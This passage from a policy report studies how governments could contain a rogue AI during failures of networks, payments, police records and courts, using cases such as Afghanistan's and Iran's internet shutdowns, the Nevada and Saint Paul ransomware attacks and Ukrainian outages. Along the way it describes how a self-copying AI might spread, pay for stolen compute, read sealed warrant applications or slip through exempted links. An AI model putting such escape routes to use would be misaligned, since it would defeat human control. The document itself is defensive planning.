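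Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025) reports that the instruction came from the telecommunications regulator and the ministry, and that four companies had warned their customers. The companies had reason to take the instruction seriously, because operators had already tried and failed to negotiate with the government over the provincial cuts (Internet Society, 2025).

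Other parts of the government seem to have known much less. A week later the authorities' chief spokesman told Sky News that he had received no official communication from the ministry about the shutdown. *Afghanistan grinds to a halt as Taliban cuts off internet* (bne IntelliNews) had reported that he blamed worn-out cables, but on 2 October he denied a similar report by another agency. A small group can order a shutdown quickly, but it cannot then easily tell everyone else why.

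The best record of the effects is *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) that draws on interviews with 111 people in 32 of the country's 34 provinces. These personal accounts have not been audited, but many of them agree.

- **Payments:** people could not withdraw money from banks or receive electronic transfers. A nurse could not buy medicine for her patients.
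- **Identity:** offices stopped processing passports and identity documents, because they needed a central data system.
- **Police:** officers used high-frequency radio and sent messengers on motorcycles. Members of the public had to walk to a checkpoint to report an emergency.
- **Hospitals:** staff registered patients by hand. A hospital in Laghman province sent messages by motorcycle, which sometimes took a full day.

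UNAMA also reports that trust between people fell during the shutdown, and that shopkeepers who normally let customers buy on credit refused to, which removed one fallback for people who couldn't pay. Engineers or guards whose wages had stopped might also be refused credit.

Karokhel (2025), in *internet cut triggers nationwide telecoms blackout*, reported that at least eight flights from Kabul were cancelled, and residents quoted in The Daily Ittefaq's *Flights suspended in Afghanistan for nationwide internet blackout* (2025) described the airport as nearly deserted. At a truck crossing with Iran, an Iranian official was trying to resolve the problem by arranging a meeting at the border.

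Health workers told UNAMA that people died during the shutdown. A doctor in Badghis province said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call in more doctors. Rumours of a coup and of American troops landing at Bagram spread because no one in authority explained the shutdown. One journalist said that some members of the authorities had tried to flee. In an AI emergency, the people who fled might be those who control access to the systems needed for the response.

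Service returned after 48 hours, reportedly on the prime minister's order. During the earlier provincial cuts, the authorities in Kandahar had first restored private links for banks, customs offices and the national identity card office, while most other users stayed offline.

### Iran, 2026

Iran disconnected itself twice in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and then for 86 days from 1 March to 26 May. Almost all of the country's international traffic passes through gateways run by two organisations, so engineers in very few places could cut off every provider. The more important of the two is the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company.

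Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) conclude in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* that the gateway discarded the traffic but left the routes in place. Iran had withdrawn many of its routes in a 2019 shutdown, but in 2026 more than 80% of its address blocks stayed visible throughout. The number of Iranian machines that answered a daily scan fell by 98% in January and by slightly more in March. Separately managed networks went silent at almost the same time, which fits a single decision at the gateway. The measurements cannot show who gave the order or how it reached the engineers.

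Iran had also built a domestic network that works without the rest of the internet. It is meant to keep government and critical services running during a long shutdown. This probably explains how Iran could stay offline for 86 days, while Afghanistan reconnected after two. The researchers measured from outside Iran, so they could not tell how well banks or card payments worked inside the country.

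If the domestic network stays up, officials can still pay people and look up records, but a rogue AI can also move between machines inside the country. So Iran's method would be most useful against an AI that was still entirely abroad, or one whose domestic copies the authorities could find quickly.

It would also be hard to tell from outside whether such a shutdown was holding. Judging by its routes alone, Iran appeared to be connected. The number of machines that seemed to answer test traffic rose about sevenfold in April and May, but the increase came from equipment at the gateway that was sending identical fake replies, even from addresses that no machine can have. Some seemingly Iranian services that appeared to survive were on foreign servers. A government relying on another country's promise to isolate an AI would need to send test traffic from several places and compare the results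 with other evidence.

| | Egypt | Afghanistan | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 days | 2 days | 17 days, then 86 days |
| Method | Routes withdrawn | Fibre network shut off | Traffic discarded at the gateway |
| Speed | Most routes gone in 20 minutes | Two-thirds of address blocks gone in 20 minutes | Nearly complete within a day |
| Source of the order | Government, to each provider | Regulator and ministry | Not established |
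| Domestic internet | Mostly failed | Failed | Designed to keep working |
| Users kept on or restored early | Provider serving the stock exchange and banks, for nearly 4 days | Banks, customs and identity offices, after an earlier cut in Kandahar | Parts of the mobile and state networks |

### Why the order of use matters

Shutting off the network requires hardly any administrative systems, but most other actions against a rogue AI need the network. Once the network is off, a department may be unable to telephone a data centre or answer its call-back. Engineers can't revoke a credential from home. Card payments fail, so a police force may have trouble buying fuel. Unlike the Iberian blackout, a network shutoff leaves the electricity on, so any copy of the AI on a machine that nobody has reached can keep running.

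Taking the other actions before cutting the network may give an AI that can copy itself more time to spread. Suppose it runs in 20 known data centres and sends a copy to one new, unknown place every 15 minutes, and that the new copies don't copy themselves. Officials can get all 20 sites switched off in two hours by telephone or in eight hours by courier. These figures are invented. A national shutoff takes 20 minutes, about as long as the main drop in Egypt.

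| What officials do first | New copies that escape | Known sites all off after |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone the sites and leave the network on | 8 | 2 hours |
| Cut the whole network, then send couriers | 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Have carriers disconnect the 20 sites, then telephone | 2 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The last row assumes that the carriers need half an hour to find and cut the right lines. Cutting only those lines gives up one extra copy to save nearly six hours. Unlike the national shutoff, it requires a record of which line serves which building. If their customer records were down, the carriers might have to cut off a whole city to be sure of disconnecting one data centre.

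The two escaped copies could still spread afterwards, so officials might cut the national network anyway. By then they could have sent electricians to the sites, told them how long to stay, and arranged for fuel depots to supply the police on credit.

Keeping some users connected reduces the damage but leaves connections that a rogue AI could use. An AI inside a bank served by Noor could have kept using the internet for nearly four days after most of Egypt lost it. The private links in Kandahar are a better model, because a connection between a bank and its branches need not reach the outside world. A government would have to choose the users and test the links beforehand.

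The government would also have to plan how to end the shutoff. The order to reconnect has to reach the carriers, and the telephones may not be working by then. Facebook's engineers had this problem in 2021, when their usual repair tools depended on the network they had broken. Officials could station someone at each carrier with a radio and a sealed code, or agree in advance on a time when service returns unless they extend the shutdown. An automatic return is less harmful to hospitals but dangerous if nobody has removed the AI by then.

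### Whether the United States could shut down the whole internet

A national shutoff does little against an AI with copies in 50 countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet on its own and at short notice. He thinks a partial, temporary shutdown might be feasible, but doubts that any method would reliably stop a capable AI.

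| Target | How many there are | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Root name servers, at the top of the internet's address directory | 13, run by 12 organisations, nine of them American | An AI could use numerical addresses without the directory |
| Routes of the largest carriers | No published list | Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States |
| Internet exchange points | More than 1,500 | Large companies also have private links to each other |
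| Submarine cables | More than 600, including planned ones | Links within countries and by satellite would remain |

The name servers are a harder target than they look, even though the other three organisations that run them are in allied countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). There are nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and many other computers remember recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day.

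When the directory did fail, the people fighting the AI might suffer more than the AI. The directory exists because people find numbers hard to remember, but an AI could have stored the numbers it needed. A hospital's software would be unable to find its servers, while two copies of the AI could still communicate.

Physical disconnection is more robust, but Vermeer thinks it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Each of those people would also have to believe an unexpected order, whether it came from a minister in their own country or from a foreign government. Disabling only the few exchanges that carry a disproportionate share of traffic would slow an AI down but not stop it.

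Vermeer adds that people would still have to remove the AI from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet. They would need to agree on what to look for, send each other tools, and report which machines were clean. ElShabrawy's missing program shows how easily this could go wrong, even for an engineer who knew exactly what he wanted. Response teams could keep removal tools and instructions on discs at each site, though a tool written before the emergency might not recognise the AI.

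He also considers detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He concludes that this is probably not viable, because its effect on machines inside buildings is very uncertain, and it could cripple the power grid people need and provoke nuclear retaliation.

### What section 706 allows

A US president who wanted to shut down domestic networks would probably look first to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which has different rules for radio and wire communications.

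After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations or put them under government control if he thinks national security or defence requires it. He can close "any facility or station for wire communication", or have the government take it over, only during a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress can end the power over wires by a resolution of both houses. Under either power, the government owes the owners fair compensation.

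A rogue AI could easily count as a national emergency, but much less clearly as a threat of war, especially if no foreign state was behind it. The president might therefore have firmer grounds to shut down mobile masts than to shut down the fibre that connects data centres. Shutting down the fibre would generally do more to contain the AI, because it carries most of the AI's traffic, while responders need the masts for their telephone calls.

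Lawyers also disagree about whether the section covers the internet. Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, but the Act defines wire communication to include signals of all kinds sent by cable. Opponents would argue that shutting down the whole internet violates freedom of speech, and that Congress would have granted such a power explicitly if it had meant to. No president has tried such a shutdown. Carriers might obey an order first and sue later, but a carrier that waited for its lawyers could delay the shutdown by hours.

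The president can sign a proclamation on paper, so an administrative failure wouldn't remove the power itself. Getting the order to dozens of carriers that have never received one would be harder. Standard Operating Procedure 303, which the government and the carriers agreed in 2006, is a partial precedent. It covers shutting down mobile service in an area, for example if someone might set off a bomb by phone. State or federal officials send their request to a single office, which questions them about the need for it and then notifies the carriers, so the carriers have to recognise only one caller. The Department of Homeland Security has withheld most of the text, so outsiders can't judge how well the procedure would work if that office lost its telephones.

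### The telephones and radios that would remain

American officials have several emergency communication services, but some depend on networks that a shutoff might close. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives a call priority when the caller dials a special number and enters a personal code. The Wireless Priority Service does the same for registered mobile phones. FirstNet, which AT&T runs under a federal contract, is a mobile network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers.

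| Service | Internet routes withdrawn, telephone networks running | Telephone networks also closed |
|---|---|---|
| Government Emergency Telecommunications Service | Probably works | Fails |
| Wireless Priority Service | Probably works | Fails |
| FirstNet | Probably works for calls | Fails unless exempted |
| Police and fire radio | Works | Mostly works |
| High-frequency radio | Works | Works |

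"Probably" appears in the table because carriers now send most calls as internet-style data, though usually over their own private networks. Priority moves a call to the front of the queue, which helps when millions of people are calling at once. It doesn't help when the network itself is down, as it was for customers of the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar after a cyberattack in December 2023. The first two services also have to recognise the caller's code or phone, so they contain a small identity system.

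Police radios can usually connect directly over a few miles even if the equipment that relays their signals fails. High-frequency radio reaches much further because the upper atmosphere bends its signals back to the ground. Each end needs only a radio, an aerial and some electricity, but the connection is slow, and reception varies with the time of day and space weather. A US federal programme called SHARES links government, industry and volunteer stations that use high-frequency radio.

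Carriers, grid operators and large data centres would each need a radio and somebody who has practised with it. They would also need a printed list of frequencies and call signs, since nobody could look them up. Anyone with a receiver, possibly including the AI, can listen to an unencrypted broadcast. The single-use codes described earlier would let a station prove that an order was genuine, but they wouldn't keep it secret.

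## Police and courts after the 2025 attacks on Nevada and Saint Paul

Police can drive to a building, break down its door and carry out the machines even if the internet and the telephones are off. They need officers, vehicles, legal authority and the building's address. Finding the address of a hidden AI depends on records that other people keep.

An investigator would probably start with the IP address of a machine that was behaving suspiciously. A public register shows which hosting company controls the address, and that company's records show which customer was using it and in which data centre. If the customer is a shell company, the investigator has to look up its directors in a company register and trace the card or bank account that paid the bill.

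Some of those records are likely to be abroad. In 2013 a panel advising President Obama found that foreign governments waited about ten months on average for the United States to answer formal requests for evidence. Emergency routes are much faster. A US provider may hand over customer records without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger. Under European Union rules that took effect in August 2026, a provider can have as little as eight hours to answer an emergency order from another member state. Providers can't answer any of these requests if they can't search their own customer databases.

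Two ransomware attacks in the summer of 2025 give some idea of how police manage without their usual records. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them.

### Nevada, August 2025

On Sunday 24 August 2025, ransomware disabled computer systems across Nevada's state government. The attacker got in on 14 May, when a state employee accidentally downloaded a doctored copy of a common administration tool, according to the state's after-action report as summarised in San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state took 102 days to discover the attack, which suggests that catching an AI within its first few hours could be hard.

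911 calls still got through. *Nevada law enforcement agencies impacted by network issues* (Garcia and Yousif, 2025) reports that the state police lines for roadside emergencies were down for most of Sunday but working again by evening. The police databases took much longer to restore.

| Service | Time until it worked again |
|---|---|
| State police dispatch lines | Less than a day |
| Warrants, criminal histories, Nevada vehicle records and the FBI's national crime database | 4 days |
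| Criminal histories and vehicle records from other states | 9 to 12 days |
| Sex-offender registry and dangerous-offender notices | Up to 22 days |

Much of this account comes from a Las Vegas police employee who spoke anonymously to The Nevada Independent for *Nevada's sex offender, restraining order databases hit in cyberattack, hobbling law enforcement*, although the governor's office confirmed parts of it. Documents also show that 911 dispatchers had no access to the databases until 28 August, a date that comes from 2 News.

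Officers could still answer calls and make arrests, but they couldn't check what people told them. If someone claimed to have a protection order, the employee said, officers had no real way to verify it. A domestic violence charity reported that officers had trouble enforcing several such orders. Officers sent to a data centre would have the same difficulty verifying that someone owned the building.

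In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada cyberattack impacts some courts, could affect sentencings* (2025), Nevada's chief justice said the attack might affect about 25 courts, because some rural courts got their internet service entirely from the executive branch. The manager of one court, in Eureka, could not use her case management system until Friday.

Nevada paid its employees on time, but the department that helps provide lawyers for people who can't afford one warned in a memo that state payment systems were down and that it had no date for their return. The state recovered about 90% of the affected data in 28 days without paying a ransom. Its insurance covered $1.3 million of outside costs, which one local security specialist thought was low.

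### Saint Paul, July 2025

The attack on Saint Paul, Minnesota's second-largest city, is closer to an AI emergency because the city caused most of the disruption itself to contain the intruder. The fullest official account is the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), which the mayor's office gave to state legislators a month later. Security software detected suspicious activity on a backup server on Friday 25 July. Staff isolated the affected servers that day and restricted remote access on Sunday. On Monday the attackers still tried to encrypt more servers, and the city shut down its whole network.

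Residents could still call 911 because the county, not the city, runs the emergency call centre, so the shutdown did not affect its systems. It did disrupt the computers in police cars, which officers use to read dispatch information and look up number plates. Officers sometimes used their radios instead, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul finds low-tech workarounds to keep city running through cyberattack response*. By 5 August, eight days after the shutdown, all the police computers were ready to reconnect to the dispatch system.

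Saint Paul's police chief said the emergency response had not suffered, but he acknowledged in FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack* that data requests and the return of evidence might take longer. The city's presentation gives no response times, so outsiders can't check his claim about emergency response. Radio dispatch is old and familiar, though, so officers plausibly reached most calls about as fast as before.

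Saint Paul's next payday was 8 August, 11 days after the shutdown. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cyberattackers Leak Parks and Rec Data*, human resources staff built spreadsheets by hand in a makeshift office and sent a test file to the city's bank three days before payday. Every employee was paid on time. The bank was working normally, and the spreadsheets would have been useless if it had been down, so we can't tell from either attack whether police would work unpaid.

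Suppliers had to wait longer for payment. Saint Paul asked 2,000 of them to register again for electronic payments, and only about 500 had done so by 6 August. Police who needed to hire a locksmith or a lorry that week might have had to promise to pay later.

#### Re-checking 3,000 people

Saint Paul could no longer be sure that only its employees had their passwords, so it called the employees to an auditorium, where staff checked their identities, had them set new passwords, and scanned their computers. After a week of planning, nearly 1,000 people came on the first day, 10 August, and about 3,000 came in three days. At that rate, a government with 30,000 employees would need a month at one site, or ten sites to finish in three days.

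Outside organisations also stopped trusting the city's systems. Partners such as Ramsey County reconnected their email to the city's only after 20 August, when an independent security firm vouched in writing that the city's system was clean. Until then, even a genuine order emailed from Saint Paul to the county might not have arrived.

The Minnesota National Guard sent 34 members of its cyber unit for 17 days. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025) reports that the unit was eight years old and had never before deployed for a cyberattack in Minnesota. Its members installed security software across the city's machines, helped get police and fire computers working, and assisted at the auditorium. One major was leaving after a 16-hour day there when a police officer flagged him down, and he stayed to fix the computer in the officer's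 car.

Saint Paul had restored 75% of its systems by 22 October, 89 days after the first alarm, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). The city took nearly a year to report in full what the attackers had stolen. According to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026), they took 43 gigabytes of data, including personal details of 12,484 people.

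Both governments recovered with a lot of outside help. The FBI, the state, a private firm and 34 members of the National Guard worked on Saint Paul's systems, and the helpers' own computers still worked. If every city in Minnesota had lost its network that week, 34 guardsmen would have been too few.

### Warrants by telephone

Police who have found the right building normally need a warrant, a judge's permission to search it and seize what is inside. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 4.1 lets a US magistrate judge issue one by telephone. The text is in U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2011), and an officer with no working computer would follow these steps:

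1. The officer writes out the warrant she wants and rings the judge.
2. The judge puts her under oath and may question her. The judge has her testimony recorded word for word, by machine or in writing.
3. She reads the warrant aloud, and the judge copies it into an original.
4. The judge makes any changes, signs the original, and adds the date and time.
5. The judge tells her to sign the judge's name on her own copy.

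The procedure doesn't need a court database or an internet connection. The rules define a telephone as any technology that carries live voice electronically, which presumably includes a police radio. If every voice link is down, the officer can still drive to the judge's house.

The rule's weakness is that it requires an oath but has no step for confirming who is calling. A judge could check the caller's identity by calling back, as a data-centre manager would to verify a minister's order.

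A judge might also ask what crime the warrant is about. Federal search warrants are mainly for evidence of a crime, contraband, and property used or meant for use in a crime. An AI acting without human help doesn't fit these categories well. An executive order of June 2026, which *The Law of Stop* discusses, directs prosecutors to prioritize "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, which implies a human user. Most judges would probably still sign the warrant if the AI had hacked into something, but an AI that had only rented machines under a false name would be a harder case.

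Sometimes investigators can act before they know where a computer is. Since 2016, federal rules have let a judge authorise a remote search of a computer whose location someone has hidden, or of hacked computers spread over many districts. By January 2025 the FBI had used such warrants to remotely delete one piece of malware from more than 4,200 American computers. Remote searches and deletions need a working network, so a national shutoff would prevent them.

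### Entering without a warrant

Officers can enter without a warrant if the owner lets them in or in certain emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* (2026) groups these emergencies by purpose.

The emergency-aid exception lets police enter a home without a warrant to help someone inside. In January 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Case v. Montana* that officers may do so if they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously hurt or about to be. They don't need probable cause, the stronger evidence that a criminal search requires. The exception would rarely apply to a data centre, because the people an AI endangers are usually somewhere else.

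The exception for "exigent circumstances" fits better. It covers police who are dealing with a crime and can't wait for a judge, for instance because someone inside is destroying evidence. A prosecutor could argue that an AI copying itself elsewhere and erasing its logs is much the same. Judges also consider how quickly the police could have got a warrant. Telephone warrants have made it harder for police to argue that they couldn't wait, but a telephone failure would make it easier again.

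Police may be slow to enter even when they have permission. In the Montana case, the officers believed a man might have shot himself but waited about 40 minutes after arriving, partly for their chief, before they went in.

German law deals with an unreachable judge more directly. The constitution requires a judge's order to search a home, and the courts extend this protection to business premises. If there is "danger in delay", a prosecutor or certain police officers can order the search instead. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2001 that they must normally try to reach a judge first and record why they could not, and in 2019 that a judge must be available every day from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. During a telephone failure, a German prosecutor who had tried and failed to reach the duty judge would have a good case for signing the order herself, but she would still need a way to get it to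 the police.

### Sealed papers in a plain envelope

Courts usually keep applications for search warrants sealed, or secret, until after the search. In August 2025 the federal courts disclosed that hackers had attacked the system lawyers use to file documents. The hackers were after sealed documents. An AI that could read sealed warrant applications would know which building the police planned to raid.

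Several courts had already gone back to paper for secret documents or did so within weeks. In late July, the federal court for eastern Virginia, which handles many national security cases, began accepting sealed documents only on paper. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota's *Standing Order 25-02* (2025) required lawyers in criminal cases to deliver or mail secret documents to the clerk's office, and forbade email. The clerk then put a placeholder in the electronic file. Another court wanted the pages in a plain envelope marked "SEALED DOCUMENT", according to KVIA.

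In late September, courts introduced a compromise that let lawyers file sealed documents electronically but let nobody open them that way afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) counted more than 20 courts that did this. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois (2025) requires lawyers who need a copy to ask the clerk for a paper one and pay a fee.

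The courts kept working while they took confidential filings on paper, so paper is a real fallback for those filings. But this was an easy test. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025) notes that the vast majority of filings are not confidential, and those stayed online. Clerks also still had their computers, so they could look up a case before storing its paper filings. The courts are replacing the filing system, and in March 2026 they planned to test the first components in six courts that year.

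### Freezing accounts and seizing servers

Some ways to stop a rogue AI consist of changing an entry in a database. A bank freezes an account by marking it so that payments out of it fail. A cloud provider suspends an account by stopping the customer's machines and blocking the login, which its contract usually allows it to do without a court order. To seize a domain name such as example.com, officials get a court order requiring the company that runs the .com directory to point the name at a different machine. *The Law of Stop* proposes giving officials emergency authority to order a stop at this level of infrastructure, so that they would not have to rely on a provider's goodwill.

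Police have combined these measures against criminals. In February 2024, agencies from ten countries took down LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, they took down 34 servers in eight countries, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people. Eurojust, which helps European prosecutors work together, had opened its case 22 months earlier, in April 2022, and held five coordination meetings to prepare. LockBit was back with a new website five days after the takedown.

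Police have since become able to act against more machines at once. In November 2025, another international operation, Endgame, took down more than 1,000 servers in four days. But this was one stage of a campaign that had been public since May 2024, and investigators already knew the targeted groups well. A government trying to stop an AI that had just escaped would have no earlier investigation of it to draw on.

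If payment, identity and administrative systems fail, officials immediately become unable to take the actions that depend on them. The failure also hinders a rogue AI that rents computers, because as a customer it relies on some of the same systems.

| Failed system | What officials can't do | What the AI can't do | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payments | Trace new payments or confirm a freeze | Pay from a bank account | Services it has already paid for |
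| Cloud provider's customer accounts | Find or suspend the AI's account | Rent more machines | Machines already running |
| Domain directory's system for changes | Redirect a name | Register a new name | Names already in use |

The failure would therefore stop an AI from growing sooner than it would shut it down. Suppose each copy needs eight rented chips at $3 an hour each, or $576 a day, and the AI has $40,000 of prepaid credit. These figures are invented. Then

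days left = 40,000 / (576 × number of copies)

Ten copies could run for about a week, or a single copy for 69 days. Large customers often pay at the end of the month instead. A provider would be unlikely to cut off every hospital and airline because the banks were down, so the AI might get the same extra credit as other customers.

An AI that uses stolen computing power doesn't have to pay for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts at four more services. If an AI runs on a stolen cloud account, the victim gets the bill, and may notice the theft only because the bill is enormous. A billing failure would remove that warning. If identity systems failed, the AI might still stay logged in until its credentials expired.

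Hijacked home computers are less useful, because the largest AI models need several specialised chips with a very fast connection between them, which few homes have. An AI could still use home computers to hide its traffic or to run smaller models, and criminals have controlled them in large numbers. Qakbot, a network that the FBI broke up in 2023, had infected about 700,000 machines.

Cryptocurrency is the other way to pay when banks fail, and it works even if every bank is shut because thousands of computers keep the record of who owns what. The sums can be large. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI identified as North Korean took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency directly, but an AI that wanted to hire people or rent from a bigger provider might have to exchange it for ordinary money, and the exchanges need banks for that. Cryptocurrency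 also needs the internet, so a network shutoff would stop these payments.

The argument that a failure harms both sides is therefore strongest for an AI that pays its bills through banks, but even then officials lose their means of acting against the AI before the failure harms it. Providers could improve the odds of stopping it by agreeing beforehand to accept no new customers and give existing ones no extra machines while identities or payments can't be checked. They would need a short printed list of exceptions, since a hospital that had just lost its own servers might urgently need to rent some.

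## Military command when civilian systems fail, in Ukraine, Iran and the United States

If there are too few police officers, or armed people are guarding the machines, a government can send soldiers to occupy or destroy a data centre. Armies have long planned for an enemy cutting their telephones and bombing their headquarters. But most bases buy electricity, and much else, from the same companies that supply nearby towns.

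### What an army has of its own

Officers get their authority from rank, so if a colonel dies or loses contact, the next most senior officer takes over without anyone having to look anything up. Radio operators can use pre-shared codes to check that an order is genuine. A minister and a data centre's staff could do the same, but armies already have the code tables and practise using them.

Outsiders cannot use the codes to check an order. If a colonel arrives at a data centre with a genuine order, the night manager still needs a call-back or a face she recognises to confirm it.

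| What the force needs | Its own source | Civilian systems it also uses |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to give orders | Rank and an order of succession | None |
| Proof that an order is genuine | Code tables and encrypted radios | Office email and logins |
| A way to send the order | Military radio and satellites | Leased lines, commercial satellites and cloud services |
| Electricity | Generators | The public grid |
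| Fuel and food | Depots and ration packs | Suppliers who restock them |
| Transport | Military lorries and aircraft | Railways, ports and airlines |

A food shortage is unlikely to end a guard deployment. Suppose 120 soldiers guard a data centre for five weeks and each eats three ration packs a day. They would need 12,600 packs. US ration packs come 12 to a case and 48 cases to a pallet, so these would fill about 22 pallets, which fit on one large lorry. Soldiers aren't supposed to live on ration packs alone for more than three weeks, so the unit would have to find fresh food by then.

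Transport is a bigger weakness, at least for large forces. In a rapid US mobilisation, civilian railways, ports and airports would carry most troops and equipment, according to *Military Mobility Depends on Secure Critical Infrastructure* (2025) from FDD, a Washington research group. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Civilian Cyber Vulnerabilities Threaten Pacific Deployment Plans*, Mark Montgomery, a former Senate staffer who works on the subject, puts the share at 95 to 98 percent. The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that deployments also rely on private communications networks and on digital logistics systems that the military shares with its contractors.

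These estimates are for a major war overseas. A hundred soldiers driving 40 miles to a data centre need only their own lorries and enough fuel. Dependence on civilian systems would matter more if a rogue AI were running in dozens of places, or in a country that had asked for American help.

The US military's office work also depends partly on civilian companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The companies keep the most secret work on separate equipment, but an order to shut down a commercial cloud region might still shut down some military software. American service members and civilian staff also use a Common Access Card to enter buildings and log in to computers. If the card system failed, guards could still check faces against the photographs on the cards, but supply clerks might be unable to order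 spare parts.

### Ukraine's telephones, December 2023

The war in Ukraine has tested the separation between military command and civilian systems. On 12 December 2023, hackers disabled Kyivstar, the country's largest telephone company. According to the Atlantic Council, the attack cut off roughly 24 million mobile subscribers and stopped about 30% of the card terminals run by PrivatBank, a big bank. Britain's defence ministry, as reported in Ukrinform's *UK intel*, estimated that more than half the population lost mobile service or internet access and that the effects lasted at least 48 hours.

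The attack also disabled air-raid sirens in some places. The head of the Kyiv region said that a second warning system covered the affected towns and that police and rescue workers would drive around with loudspeakers where there were problems (Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator*). Loudspeakers work without a network, but the crews using them still need a way to learn that missiles are coming.

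Ukraine denied that the cyberattack on Kyivstar had affected its armed forces' communications, and the company had restored most services by 14 December (The Record, *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of ‘highest-impact’ hacks of the war*). Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters a few weeks later that the military was not greatly affected because it did not rely on telephone companies. A security blogger quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) thought otherwise, because much of the military's communication went over mobile phones.

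Both accounts may be partly right. A brigade headquarters can have its own radios while a soldier at the front arranges a lift by phone. Officials at war have a reason to deny damage, but the blogger was commenting on the day of the attack, before anyone could have measured its effects. The evidence shows at most that losing the largest telephone company for two days did not visibly stop the army from fighting.

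Ukrainian units also had Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and many rely on it. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that it was down along the entire front. The army's apparent resilience in 2023 is therefore evidence that it could do without Kyivstar, but not that it could do without civilian companies in general.

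### Ukraine's state registers, December 2024

A year later, on 19 December 2024, hackers attacked the databases of Ukraine's justice ministry, which runs about 60. NV's *Ministry of Justice restores three key registers after cyberattack* lists the main targets as the registers of births and marriages, companies, and property. The hackers claimed to have destroyed the data and its backup copies in Poland. The later recovery suggests they had not destroyed everything.

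The Record reported that Diia, a government app with more than 21 million users, suspended dozens of services that draw on the registers, including child benefit and business registration. Officials expected to restore the registers within two weeks, but the work took longer.

| What people couldn't do | When it became possible again |
|---|---|
| Apply through Diia to exempt an employee from the draft | 26 December, for most employers |
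| Register a birth or marriage in the state database | 4 January |
| Complete most property sales | About 20 January |

*Ukraine restores marriage registers, improves mobilisation deferral after Russian large-scale cyberattack* (Volokita, 2025) gives the date for births and marriages, and Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) gives the date for property. Police trying to find out who owned a Ukrainian data centre that month might have had to ask the electricity company or the neighbours.

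Ukraine's defence ministry keeps its own register of people liable for military service, called Oberih. The ministry said its registers kept working, according to 112.ua's *The 'Reserve+' system has restricted an important feature* (2024). But officials also need to know who is exempt from conscription, and some of that information comes from civilian records. For example, a father of three can defer his service, and an official would check the register of births to see how many children he has.

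The ministry therefore suspended deferral applications in Reserve+, the app in which people carry their military registration document. It said the app itself had also been disrupted on the day of the attack. When a reporter asked deputy prime minister Olha Stefanishyna what people should do if they couldn't generate the document, she replied that this was the defence ministry's responsibility (Ukrainska Pravda's *Registers and applications of Ukraine's Defence Ministry not affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024)).

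As a fallback, on 24 December the government extended by a month all mobilization exemptions for essential employees that had been valid on the day of the attack (UNN's *Cabinet extends reservations from mobilization for a month due to cyberattack*). The extension required no checks and let power engineers and railway workers stay in their jobs. Interfax-Ukraine (2024) reported that new applications reopened on 26 December, although companies still couldn't apply for employees at their branches.

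The official statements don't give a figure for how many fewer people the army drafted, if any. Even a complete halt to conscription would have taken weeks to affect the front, because recruits have to train first. An army trying to contain an AI would use soldiers it already had.

A government could use the same kind of extension in an AI emergency to keep staff passes and fuel accounts valid while the records were unavailable. It should not extend every computer login, because a rogue AI might be using some of them.

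### Bank Sepah, June 2025 and after

Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank, pays the armed forces. The United States sanctioned it in 2018 for supporting the defence ministry, according to Axios' *Pro-Israel hackers claim cyberattack on Iranian bank* (2025). On 17 June 2025, the fifth day of a war between Israel and Iran, the pro-Israel hacking group Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed the bank's data.

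The most detailed account comes from Hamidreza Amouzegar, a senior engineer at Dotin, which makes software for Iranian banks. He wrote that the main data centre had stopped working, with its stored data apparently corrupted, and that the backup site had failed in the same way. Engineers rebuilt the system from partial backups kept offline. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) reports that basic card payments returned on 20 June and that, by his account, the bank had fully recovered by 27 June.

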